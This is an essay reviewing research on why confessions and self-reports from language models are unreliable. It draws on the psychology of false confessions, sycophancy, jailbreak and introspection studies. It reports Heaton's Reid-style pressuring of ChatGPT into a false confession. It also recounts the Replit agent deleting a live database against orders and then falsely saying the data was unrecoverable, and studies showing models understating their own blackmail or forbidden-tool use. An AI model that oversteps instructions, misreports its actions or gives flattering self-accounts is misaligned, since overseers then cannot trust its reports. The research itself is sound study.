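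A high score shows how a person responds to suggestions that the examiner knows to be false, but not whether any particular confession is false. An ordinary interrogation never tests this response. David MacKenzie confessed to murdering two elderly women and then to sex crimes he could not have committed. In a similar test, he also confessed to an invented murder. A court later overturned his two murder convictions, partly because his other confessions had undermined his credibility.

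### Where the details come from

In 1964, New York detectives questioned George Whitmore, a 19-year-old, for 26 hours without recording the interrogation. They obtained a 61-page confession to three murders and a rape. It accurately described the scene of two of the murders, including facts that the public didn't know. But on the day of those two murders, Whitmore had been in southern New Jersey, watching Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech on television.

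People have good reason to find detail persuasive, since an innocent person would be unlikely to guess what was in the victim's room. A Pennsylvania court relied on this reasoning when it refused Bruce Godschalk a DNA test, noting that his confession to two rapes contained details that were not available to the public. He eventually got the test, and it cleared him.

The argument from detail works only if the suspect had no other way to learn the facts. Suspects under interrogation usually do, because the police know many of the facts too. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, examined the first 38 false confessions in the Innocence Project's files on DNA exonerations and found that 36 contained accurate facts that weren't public. In an expanded set of 66 cases, 62 did. All of these people had been convicted, and detailed confessions are more likely to lead to a conviction, so the proportion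 among all false confessions may be lower. Even so, these cases show that innocent people can give accurate, non-public details.

Researchers use the term "contamination" for cases where a questioner passes such details to a suspect. Police sometimes do this deliberately, but they can also do it without noticing when they ask leading questions, show photographs of the scene, or talk freely to a suspect they assume already knows the facts. Suspects also pick up details from news reports and local gossip. It is easy to lose track of where a detail came from. The Intercept describes cases in which police let a detail slip and hours later told the suspect that he or she had supplied it. Without a recording of the whole interrogation, nobody can reliably establish who mentioned a detail first.

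Other details are persuasive even though nobody can check them. Appleby and colleagues (2013) analyzed 20 false confessions and found that 80 percent quoted the victim's supposed words, while 40 percent expressed remorse or apologized. In a mock trial, detailed confessions led to more convictions than a simple admission of guilt. But a conversation with the victim is easy to invent, so it should add little to anyone's confidence. A detail is much stronger evidence if the questioner didn't know it at the time and later confirmed it.

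A confession can also distort the evidence that is supposed to confirm it. In an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2016), participants had been in the same room as a woman during a theft next door. Of those told that she denied the theft, 95 percent continued to support her alibi, compared with 45 percent of those told that she had admitted it. In DNA exonerations that involved a false confession and other mistaken evidence, the confession had usually come first. Evidence that agrees with a confession is therefore weaker support if the people who produced it already knew about the confession.

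### The Reid technique and its defenders

Much of the criticism concerns the Reid technique, which John Reid, a former Chicago police officer, developed in the mid-20th century as an alternative to beating suspects. *The Cutting Edge of Confession Evidence* (French, 2019) describes it as by far the most influential interrogation method in the United States.

The technique has two stages. In an initial interview, the investigator asks 15 to 20 set questions and looks for supposed signs of lying, such as slouching or avoiding eye contact. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows, starting with a flat statement that the suspect is guilty. The investigator cuts off denials and presents evidence, which in the United States may be invented, while offering sympathetic explanations for the crime. The investigator then asks the suspect to choose between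 two versions of guilt, such as a cold-blooded killing or an accident. Once the suspect accepts one, the investigator works toward a full account.

Reid became well known for getting Darrel Parker to confess to raping and murdering his own wife. Parker was innocent and eventually won a $500,000 settlement, as The Intercept notes.

The technique's proponents say that the initial interview screens out innocent people, but it doesn't do this well. Laypeople can tell lies from truth only about 54 percent of the time, and training doesn't reliably improve on that. The proponents also say that the tactics persuade the guilty without compelling the innocent to confess. Russano and colleagues point out that the Reid manual gave no scientific data for this claim, and their own results contradict it.

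Proponents also object that laboratory studies are unrealistic. *False Confessions*, a 2025 review that Reid's company presents on its website, argues that staged exercises with students and volunteers can't reproduce the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. French replies with an analysis of four decades of research, which found that lies were no easier to detect when the stakes were high. But that concerns only lie detection. Russano and colleagues accept that confession rates may be lower in real cases, though they expect the same psychological processes to operate.

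The objection is a good reason not to apply the ratios of 7.67 and 2.02 to police interrogations, where nobody has measured equivalent ratios. But it does little to support the claim that innocent people don't confess, because the people exonerated by DNA had confessed to real police, many of them in murder cases.

The manual also denies that minimization amounts to promising leniency, and attributes any such impression to suspects' "wishful thinking." But in Kassin and McNall (1991), people with no stake in the case read transcripts of an interrogation, and those whose version included minimizing remarks expected a lighter sentence, as if the detective had promised one. The proponents and their critics largely agree about contamination, since Reid's company advises investigators to keep some facts of the crime from the suspect.

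Most researchers agree with the critics. In a 2018 survey of 87 experts on confessions, 94 percent said that the link between false evidence and false confessions was well enough established to present in court. Kassin, one of the method's leading critics, led the survey, but experiments also support the critics. Catlin and colleagues (2023) combined the experiments to compare accusatory methods with interviews that build rapport and ask open questions. Under accusatory methods, the odds of a false confession were 3.83 times as high, and the odds of a true one were 0.56 times as high. Pressure produced more true confessions than plain accusation in Russano's experiment, but in this comparison open questioning produced more true confessions than accusatory methods and fewer false ones.

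Police in England and Wales have used a method of this kind since 1992. In the United States, Kassin and colleagues recommend recording every interrogation in full, requiring evidence before one begins, and banning the use of false evidence.

### What the human cases depend on

Three features of human suspects account for much of this evidence, and a comparison with language models has to consider each of them.

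A suspect usually remembers whether they committed the crime. This is why guilty students in Russano's experiment confessed so much more often than innocent ones when the experimenter used neither tactic. The tactics weakened an existing link between guilt and confession. If a speaker has no memory of an event and no other access to the facts, that link doesn't exist, and they are as likely to confess to a false accusation as to a true one. The computer-crash experiment is closer to this situation, because the students could doubt whether they had touched the key and had to rely on what seemed plausible and what someone else said. This makes it a poor imitation of most police interrogations but a better comparison for a model asked about a training run it can't remember.

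Suspects also want the pressure to stop. In proven false confessions where the interrogation's length is known, the average was 16.3 hours. North American investigators estimate that a typical interrogation lasts about 1.6 hours. Kassin told The Intercept that ChatGPT lacks many human vulnerabilities, "like stress, fatigue, and sleep deprivation." If a model yields to pressure under questioning, the cause must be something else, such as a trained tendency to agree with users.

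Finally, a confession can be internalized only if questioning can change what the suspect believes. Reilly's belief outlasted the question that prompted it, and the false memories in the Nebraska case lasted for decades. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that accepts an accusation in one conversation will normally start the next one with no trace of it. Consistent answers within one conversation therefore don't show that the model has come to believe anything.

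Contamination doesn't depend on any of these features. The speaker only has to take in a detail and repeat it later, which a model can do because everything the questioner has said is in its context.

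## How language models give way to suggestion

Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, wanted to know whether interrogation tactics that produce false confessions in people would work on a chatbot. In a 2026 exercise that The Intercept reported, he accused ChatGPT of hacking into his email and texting his contacts, neither of which it could do.

ChatGPT denied the accusation. Heaton was following the Reid technique, so he pressed on and told ChatGPT that things would go better for it if it confessed. It kept replying, correctly, that it could not have hacked his email. Heaton then found the name of a real OpenAI employee and falsely claimed that this person had told him about an architectural flaw that made the hack possible. According to Heaton, ChatGPT still described the accusation as impossible but indicated that it couldn't prove his claims wrong.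 He then offered to write a confession for it to sign, and eventually found wording that it would endorse.

The confession is more guarded than the accusation. In it, ChatGPT states that an OpenAI investigation found that a system "associated with this ChatGPT session" had sent unauthorized texts because of an architectural flaw, and adds, "I accept this conclusion." It doesn't mention the email account. OpenAI hadn't investigated, and Heaton had supplied both the alleged crime and the explanation for it. If there had been an investigation, accepting the result would have been sensible, because the company can inspect records that the model can't.

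Heaton's single informal case shows that ChatGPT can endorse an accusation that is certainly false, so its endorsement alone can't establish that an accusation is true. The case doesn't show how often this happens, because Heaton kept changing his approach until one worked. It also doesn't show which tactic was responsible, since the invented informant might have failed without the offer to draft the text. And because no version of ChatGPT had actually hacked his email, the case provides no rate of true confessions, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

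### Yielding to a claim in the question

Researchers have measured something like both of the tendencies on Gudjonsson's scale, yielding and shifting, in language models.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call a model suggestible when its confidence in a claim rises because the claim is in the prompt. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone named Kang Ji-hwan might say there is a 60 percent chance that Kang was born in 1980 when asked about that year. It might say 60 percent again when asked separately about 1990, although at most one of the two years can be right.

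To test for this, they gave the model Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions, generated ten candidate answers to each, and asked the model about every candidate separately. The probabilities of mutually exclusive answers should add up to no more than 1, but the model's often added up to more. The totals tended to be higher for questions it had answered wrongly, which are mostly the ones it has learned less about. When the total exceeds 1, the researchers correct for this by dividing the model's confidence in a claim by its total confidence in all the competing claims. If the two birth years were the only candidates, each 60 percent would become 50 percent.

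Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that yielding may not be irrational, since hearing someone mention a claim can be a reason to take it more seriously. But a model has almost no information about the events of its own training, so it is especially likely to yield when asked about them. If one user asks whether the developer removed criticism of itself from the training data, the model may rate this as likely. If the next user asks whether the developer left such criticism in, the model may rate that as likely too.

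### Giving up a correct answer

A model that has the right answer can abandon it when a user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user over the evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly attribute it to training on human approval.

Such training adjusts a model toward the answers that raters prefer, and raters can only judge how good an answer seems to them. If a user insists on a wrong date, a rater who shares the mistake, or who likes a gracious reply better than a contradiction, will choose the answer that agrees. Even a slight preference can have a large effect over many thousands of comparisons. Goedecke recalls in *Do not yell at the language model* that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users even when they described delusions. The company toned the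 model down within days and blamed how it had set up the model to learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Islam and colleagues measured sycophancy in five models. They took 462 questions about pictures, such as clock faces and tissue samples, and kept those that a model answered correctly without pressure. They then suggested a wrong answer in five ways, from a plain statement to claims of authority or popular agreement. The wrong answer came either with the question or after the model had replied correctly. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the five kinds of pressure.

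| Model | Wrong answer comes with the question | Wrong answer comes after a correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |

Adopting a wrong answer included in the question resembles yielding, and dropping a correct answer already given resembles shifting. The two don't always occur together. Grok kept most of its answers once it had given them, while Claude dropped more.

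Plainly stating the wrong answer was the most effective pressure overall. When the statement came with the question, models adopted the wrong answer 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent when the user claimed authority. A questioner therefore doesn't need to threaten or deceive a model to change what it says.

Writing out its reasoning first doesn't protect a model either, because pressure can change the reasoning as well as the conclusion. When the researchers restored a model's original reasoning on math questions and let it answer again, it returned to 79 percent of the answers it had abandoned.

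### How much the wording matters

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested eight small open models on questions that each model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user contradicted the model and, if it kept its answer, went on to assert a specific false answer confidently, repeat it and appeal to authority. The models explicitly adopted the false answer, or "collapsed," in 52 to 96 percent of cases. Larger models seemed to collapse less often. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate was 90 percent for a model with 2 billion parameters and 55 percent for one with 9 billion.

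In a separate test on three of the models, the researchers compared one standard contradiction with 12 alternatives that two people had written independently. Changing only the wording lowered the average collapse rate by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points, so the standard sentence must have been unusually effective. The alternatives also varied widely. In one Qwen model, their collapse rates ranged from 22 points below the standard wording's to 8 points above it. The researchers tested each model on only 23 to 37 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both writers' alternatives lowered the average rate in every model.

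Islam and colleagues found that the kind of pressure mattered more than its wording. When they paraphrased each kind three times, the differences between kinds were about twice as large as those between paraphrases. But neither result justifies applying a collapse rate from an experiment to an interrogation that used different words.

How a false claim is presented earlier in a conversation also affects whether a model repeats it. Dutta and colleagues took 167 conversations in which a model had already given in to a false claim and asked again. When the history presented the claim as fact and included the model's own false answer, the models repeated the falsehood in 70 cases. When it presented the claim as an unverified quotation, they repeated it in 13.

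Developers can't solve the problem by having models ignore objections, because users are often right. When a model reversed an answer, Dutta and colleagues had it answer twice more in fresh conversations and accepted the result only if the two answers agreed. This eliminated the false answers that had persisted, but there were only 2 of those in 200 cases. In 200 other cases, where the user's correction was genuine, the number of right answers fell from 163 to zero because the fresh conversations left out the correction as well as the pressure.

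### What a jailbreak adds

Some jailbreaks only stop the model from refusing, while others also give it a role to play or include the answer in the question.

Removing a refusal has the best chance of producing true statements, since the model might then answer as accurately as it would have without the refusal. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this by training models to refuse harmless questions about math and biology, so they knew the right answers and how accurate each model had been before the training. They tried eight types of jailbreak and measured the share of its original accuracy that a model lost on the questions it answered. This share is the "jailbreak tax", so a fall in accuracy from 90 to 45 percent would be a tax of 50 percent.

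Some jailbreak methods barely reduced accuracy, but those that substantially changed the request reduced it by up to 92 percent. A jailbreak's success at getting answers did not predict whether the answers were correct.

In those tests, on models from 2024, larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when it tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The average loss was 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5, the least capable, but 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at maximum length. Across the models, the loss was 12 percent on the test that relied most on recall and 22 percent on the one that required the most reasoning. These figures are close to a best case, because the researchers tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and test and kept the most accurate.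 Still, the use of a jailbreak is no longer enough reason to dismiss a statement from a leading model.

Both groups asked about subjects that the models had learned. A jailbreak that preserves a model's knowledge of biology can't give it knowledge it never had of its training run, and may make it less likely to admit ignorance. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes models whose refusals researchers had removed with further training that rewarded compliance. These models claimed to carry out requests even when they couldn't, and they nearly always invented information when asked about things that don't exist. A short round of extra training that rewarded them for acknowledging impossible requests greatly reduced the problem without restoring their refusals of harmful requests. Refusing to share information and admitting ignorance are therefore separable, although removing one can weaken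 the other. Ordinary jailbreaks may have a smaller effect, because a prompt is less drastic than retraining.

If a jailbreak assigns a role, the answer may be fiction, as Qwen's São Paulo birthplace was. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* argues that even ordinary questions to a chatbot about itself begin "a creative writing exercise." Users can also create a role unintentionally by accusing the model. Goedecke argues that a model tries to stay consistent with what it has already written, so making it confess to errors pushes it toward the character of an incompetent assistant. Goedecke gives no measurements, but the idea is consistent with the drift Lu and colleagues observed when users pressed models to reflect on themselves.

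When the question supplies the answer, as in Heaton's exercise, the model's agreement is weak evidence, and any details that follow may be no better. *HACK* (2025) describes earlier research on "snowballing," in which a model that has given one false answer then produces increasingly elaborate false explanations. If a user gets a model to agree that its developer trained it on private emails and then asks whose, the model may well list names, and these may look like a discovery because the user didn't supply them.

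### Replit and Grok

Models also give false accounts of themselves without any jailbreak. In July 2025 an AI agent from the coding platform Replit, which could write and run code on its own, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

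Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze on changes, so the question already contained the confession. The agent said yes and called it a catastrophic failure. When asked to rate the severity, it gave itself 95 out of 100, and it later said that it had "panicked instead of thinking." Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that the agent had confessed to being "lazy and deceptive" earlier in the project.

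Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's main admission, that it had deleted the data. But the agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data himself. According to Replit's guide, quoted in The Stack, restoring an earlier version also reverses changes to the database. SaaStr describes the agent's claim as deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance explains the claim at least as well.

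The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. An agent's context normally includes the commands it has run, so this one could have reported the deletion accurately. But the context wouldn't have included a record of why the model chose those commands, and "I panicked" is a common human excuse. Even so, SaaStr repeated the explanation in its account of the incident, writing that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

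After X briefly suspended Grok's account on August 11, 2025, the chatbot gave contradictory explanations to users who asked why. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, lists several of them. In one, Grok attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In others, it blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, or users who had flagged incorrect answers. Grok also claimed that Musk and xAI were censoring it and that a July update had loosened its filters. Gizmodo quotes another answer, in which Grok denied that it had been suspended and called the reports "likely misinformation."

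The denial was false, and one of the other answers may have been right. X gave no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it. He had an interest in playing down the Gaza explanation, but the contradictory answers support his claim about Grok, since a system with access to the reason probably wouldn't have given so many different ones. Anyone who saw only the censorship answer could easily have mistaken it for a leak.

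These cases also make it harder to use a model's ordinary answers as a baseline for its jailbroken ones, because when the two disagree, both may be fabrications.

### Which type of false confession fits

Unlike suspects, models have no fear or fatigue, which is one objection to comparing the two. Kassin thinks this makes Heaton's result more troubling. If ChatGPT confesses without those weaknesses, he asks, "then who isn't vulnerable?" Balko takes the same view in *Why would ChatGPT "confess" to a crime it didn't commit?*

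Kassin is right that a false confession doesn't require exhaustion, since the students in his computer-crash experiment signed without hours of questioning. But ChatGPT may still be easier to persuade than people are. Unlike most suspects, it had no memory of past events to compare with the accusation, and its training had probably rewarded agreement.

Grok's false explanations fit the voluntary type of false confession poorly. Grok gave them without pressure, but people who confess voluntarily usually have a motive, and there is no evidence that Grok had one.

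Dutta and colleagues' results allow a better comparison with compliant and internalized confessions. After a model adopted a false answer, they asked it the same question in a new conversation, and it answered correctly 78 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model. The correct answer was usually still available to the model, just as a person who makes a compliant confession still knows the truth.

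The models differed much more within the original conversation. One version of DeepSeek's R1 returned to the right answer in all 62 cases, while the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did so in 24 of 300. Llama's result looks more like internalization. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap between Llama's results in old and new conversations. In a later test with identical wording, Llama answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation in its context, and in 42 of 46 when the context held only the original question and a neutral reply. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in that test showed no statistically reliable difference.

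Neither type fits statements about training well, because in both, the speaker starts with knowledge that the confession contradicts or replaces. Dutta and colleagues ensured that their models had such knowledge by choosing questions the models could already answer. A model questioned about an event in its training usually has no correct answer to return to, so a new conversation will probably produce another guess. Most such statements are better described as confabulation than as any type of confession. Psychologists use the term for a plausible account that someone gives without knowing the facts and without meaning to deceive.

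## What models can report about themselves

Models often confabulate about their training, but some of their reports about their habits and internal workings are accurate. An accurate report doesn't always require self-knowledge. For example, a model's report that it sometimes gives in when users push back is probably right, but anyone who has read about chatbots could have guessed it.

Introspection means access to facts about oneself that an outside observer with the same information would lack. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) turns this definition into a test. A model has introspected on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. By this standard, "I am GPT-4o" is unlikely to be introspection even when true, because the name was probably in the training data or the prompt.

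A model might have access to what is happening inside it as it answers, to how it tends to behave, or to what happened during its training. Access to one doesn't imply access to another. A person can notice a headache without being able to remember their first birthday or predict how they would act in a fire. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) separates "state introspection," about current internal states, from "trait introspection," about learned behavior.

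### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can test a model's reports about its present state by creating that state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

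At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A true false-positive rate of 3 percent could still produce that result, so a cautious estimate of the likelihood ratio is about 7.

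The rest of its answers are less trustworthy. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense," and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishment. When the model was asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on where in the network they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4 to 32 percent. Neither model gave a false alarm in control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple." Lederman and Mahowald conclude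 that the models detect that something is odd but not what it is, and then make up the content. A model's correct report of an injection is therefore not good evidence that the details it gives are accurate.

Even a model that answers "yes" may be reacting to anything irregular, rather than detecting an injected concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. A jailbreak is also an irregular input, so a jailbroken model that reports something strange inside it may be reacting to the user's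 prompt.

Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models, so those experiments fail the outsider test.

Post-training seems to create this ability to detect injections. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reported an injection about 40 percent of the time when there was one and 42 percent of the time when there wasn't. The post-trained version gave no false alarms. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared at the stage that trains the model to prefer one of two answers. A user who tries to bypass post-training to reach a more candid model may therefore get one that reports noticing things whether or not they are there.

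### Predicting one's own behavior

Binder and colleagues applied their test to dispositions. They gave models hypothetical prompts and asked about simple properties of the answers the models would give, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Without extra training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on thousands of examples of its own behavior and fine-tuned other models on the same examples.

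After this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own answers more accurately (49.4 percent) than Llama did (36.6 percent). *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that such a gap can arise without introspection if two models differ in their training data or built-in biases.

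Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out internally what it would answer and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as whether a movie review they wrote would be positive. An interrogator would most want to know whether a model will change its answer when a user asks, "Are you sure?", but the models had no advantage over other models in predicting this about themselves. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

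Blandfort and Pawar found that models were weak at predicting their own behavior in areas that matter more in practice. The nine evaluations included tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and blackmail in a staged scenario. The study had 12 entries: six small and midsize models, plus three frontier models from 2026 that were each entered twice, once with reasoning and once without.

Each evaluation measured behavior under several conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates. A model that can report its own behavior accurately should at least predict the highest rates for the subjects where it gave in most often. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and behavior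 across the evaluations.

| Information provided | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured behavior in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (a different model, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

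The difference in the last row is small enough to be chance, but self-knowledge should have produced the opposite difference. The middle row also counts against self-knowledge. A model's record helps to predict its behavior, but the model predicts no better from that record than another model does.

Similarity between models could explain these results for factual knowledge, where only about 4 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, leaving little individual behavior to report. But in a test of whether an airline's customer-service agent would break company policy, about 97 percent of that variation was specific to the model, and self-reports still correlated with behavior at only 0.01. This correlation is imprecise because the test had just seven conditions.

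The researchers also checked whether a model's predictions fit its own behavior better than other models' behavior. When a model could see the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. The best predictor of a given model's behavior in the study was the average measured behavior of the other models, which correlated with it at 0.53.

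Blandfort and Pawar interpret the answers as descriptions of AI assistants in general, and point out that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own behavior.

Models reported rates of harmful behavior for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. The bias is toward flattering answers rather than just low numbers, because models predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general on the knowledge test, where a high score is flattering. In an evaluation that tempted models to use a forbidden tool, every model said it would never do so, but their self-reports averaged 42 points below the measured rates.

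Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is possible. But when frontier models had the exact questions, their predictions fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. A more capable model may understand AI assistants better in general, which would improve its predictions about all of them.

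The study doesn't necessarily contradict Binder and colleagues. A model computes a single answer when it processes the question, so fine-tuning can teach it to report something about that answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model would do something across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar tried fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior they were trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

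### Describing a learned tendency

Models can be better at describing a tendency that researchers have just trained into them, as Bozoukov and colleagues' gambling and coding models were. Lederman and Mahowald write that Betley and colleagues had already found this ability in models trained to make risky decisions, among other things (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025).

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the ability isn't universal and is specific to each task. *Introspection Adapters* calls the ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to report on themselves. A high success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an unmodified model would describe itself the same way.

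An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) is harder to explain as guesswork. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying, and the models then reported the weights accurately. The models couldn't have worked out random weights from general knowledge about AI. Their reports might come from stored knowledge about themselves rather than from observing their own processing, but they would be informative either way.

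Bozoukov and colleagues' work suggests how a model could describe a tendency it was never told about. They reproduced nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect on behavior by adding a single direction to the model's activations. The same direction that leads a model to choose a gamble may also make it more likely to use the word "bold" when it describes itself. If so, a behavior that appears only in special circumstances should be harder to report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites research which found that models had more difficulty reporting a behavior when it depended on a trigger.

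A model can also follow a rule without being able to state it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The training prompts never mentioned the ban. The share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4 percent to about 90 percent. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the model named fewer of the banned ones than before training. The average fell from 0.48 of the five to 0.16 when it learned from example recipes, and to 0.07 when it learned from rewards.

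Agarwal argues that the model could still access the information, because its answers about which ingredients it would use matched its recipes 87.8 percent of the time, while guesses based on how often it used each ingredient matched 77.4 percent of the time. This evidence is weak because the model left out garlic in only 19 percent of cases in that test, so it evidently wasn't following the ban. Listing a dish's ingredients is also very close to writing the recipe.

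### From a tendency to its cause

The gambling model's self-description may not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, because an outsider could easily infer the model's taste for risk from the fine-tuning examples. But investigators usually can't see the training data, so the description is still useful to them if it depends on what the model learned.

The description may depend on the tendency but not on the data or method that produced it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* describes research in which models misaligned by different fine-tuning had similar internal representations of misalignment. A direction taken from one model could remove the misalignment in others. If different training leaves nearly the same trace, a model can't identify its training from that trace.

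A model also cannot reconstruct its training by simulating it. It can work out how it would answer a question because it has the question and its current weights, but it no longer has the batch of text and the earlier weights it would need to simulate a training step.

Suppose a model says, "I agree with users too readily because human raters rewarded me for it." An investigator can measure whether the model agrees too readily. The reason it gives is the standard explanation for sycophancy, which many models would offer about any assistant. That explanation may well be correct, but if this model would have given it after a different kind of training, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, which makes the explanation weak evidence of how the model was trained. An investigator can check this by asking another model why AI assistants in general agree too readily. If it gives the same explanation,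 the first model's version is little evidence about that model in particular.

A more unusual report is more useful to an investigator. If a model's output states that it favors one obscure software library, and tests confirm this, something in its training probably caused the preference, though the model's explanation of the cause adds little.

### Whether pressure makes self-reports more accurate

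Someone defending jailbreaks might argue that if models understate their own bad behavior when asked politely, pressure that makes them stop understating it should bring their answers closer to the truth.

Pressure might make a model's reports about itself more accurate on average without making them more informative. Suppose a model abandons correct answers 10 percent of the time in history, 30 percent in law and 50 percent in biology, but reports 0 percent for all three. Under pressure, it reports 30 percent for all three. The average error falls from 30 percentage points to about 13, and the reports are no longer too low on average. But they still don't show in which subject the model is most likely to abandon a correct answer.

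Blandfort and Pawar found much the same when they tried to get past models' denials by rewording the questions in slang and implying that models do such things all the time. In the forbidden-tool evaluation, one model had predicted zero throughout, but with the new wording its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with its behavior. The other models responded to the same wording with denials or noise. Across all the variations, models' predictions consistently ranked the conditions less accurately when the models were pushed to admit more. The researchers also let small models say only how many behaviors on a list they would engage in, so that they never had to admit to a particular one, but the average correlation was zero.

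The one success shows that a denial can hide real information, but an investigator without behavioral measurements can't tell that case from the others. Asking about AI agents in general also removes much of the flattering bias without a jailbreak, and the answers predict the model's behavior at least as well.

The injection experiments provide better support for pressure. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised the model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false-positive rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. Even with the added false positives, a "yes" from the modified model was almost nine times as likely on a trial with an injection as on one without. But if only one trial in a hundred had contained an injection, about 92 percent of its "yes" answers would have been false alarms.

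A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. Its sensitivity to injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Other ways of making models more forthcoming are less dependable. Lindsey tested versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals, and some of them often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. Gemma also began to confabulate when the researchers presented the test as a story or as a dialogue between named characters, much as many jailbreaks do.

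In the successful cases, the researchers had put a concept into the model's activations, so there was something for a more forthcoming model to report. The same could be true of a hidden trait that still affects how a model behaves. But the model has no record of a past training event to report.

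## Tests on models with known secrets

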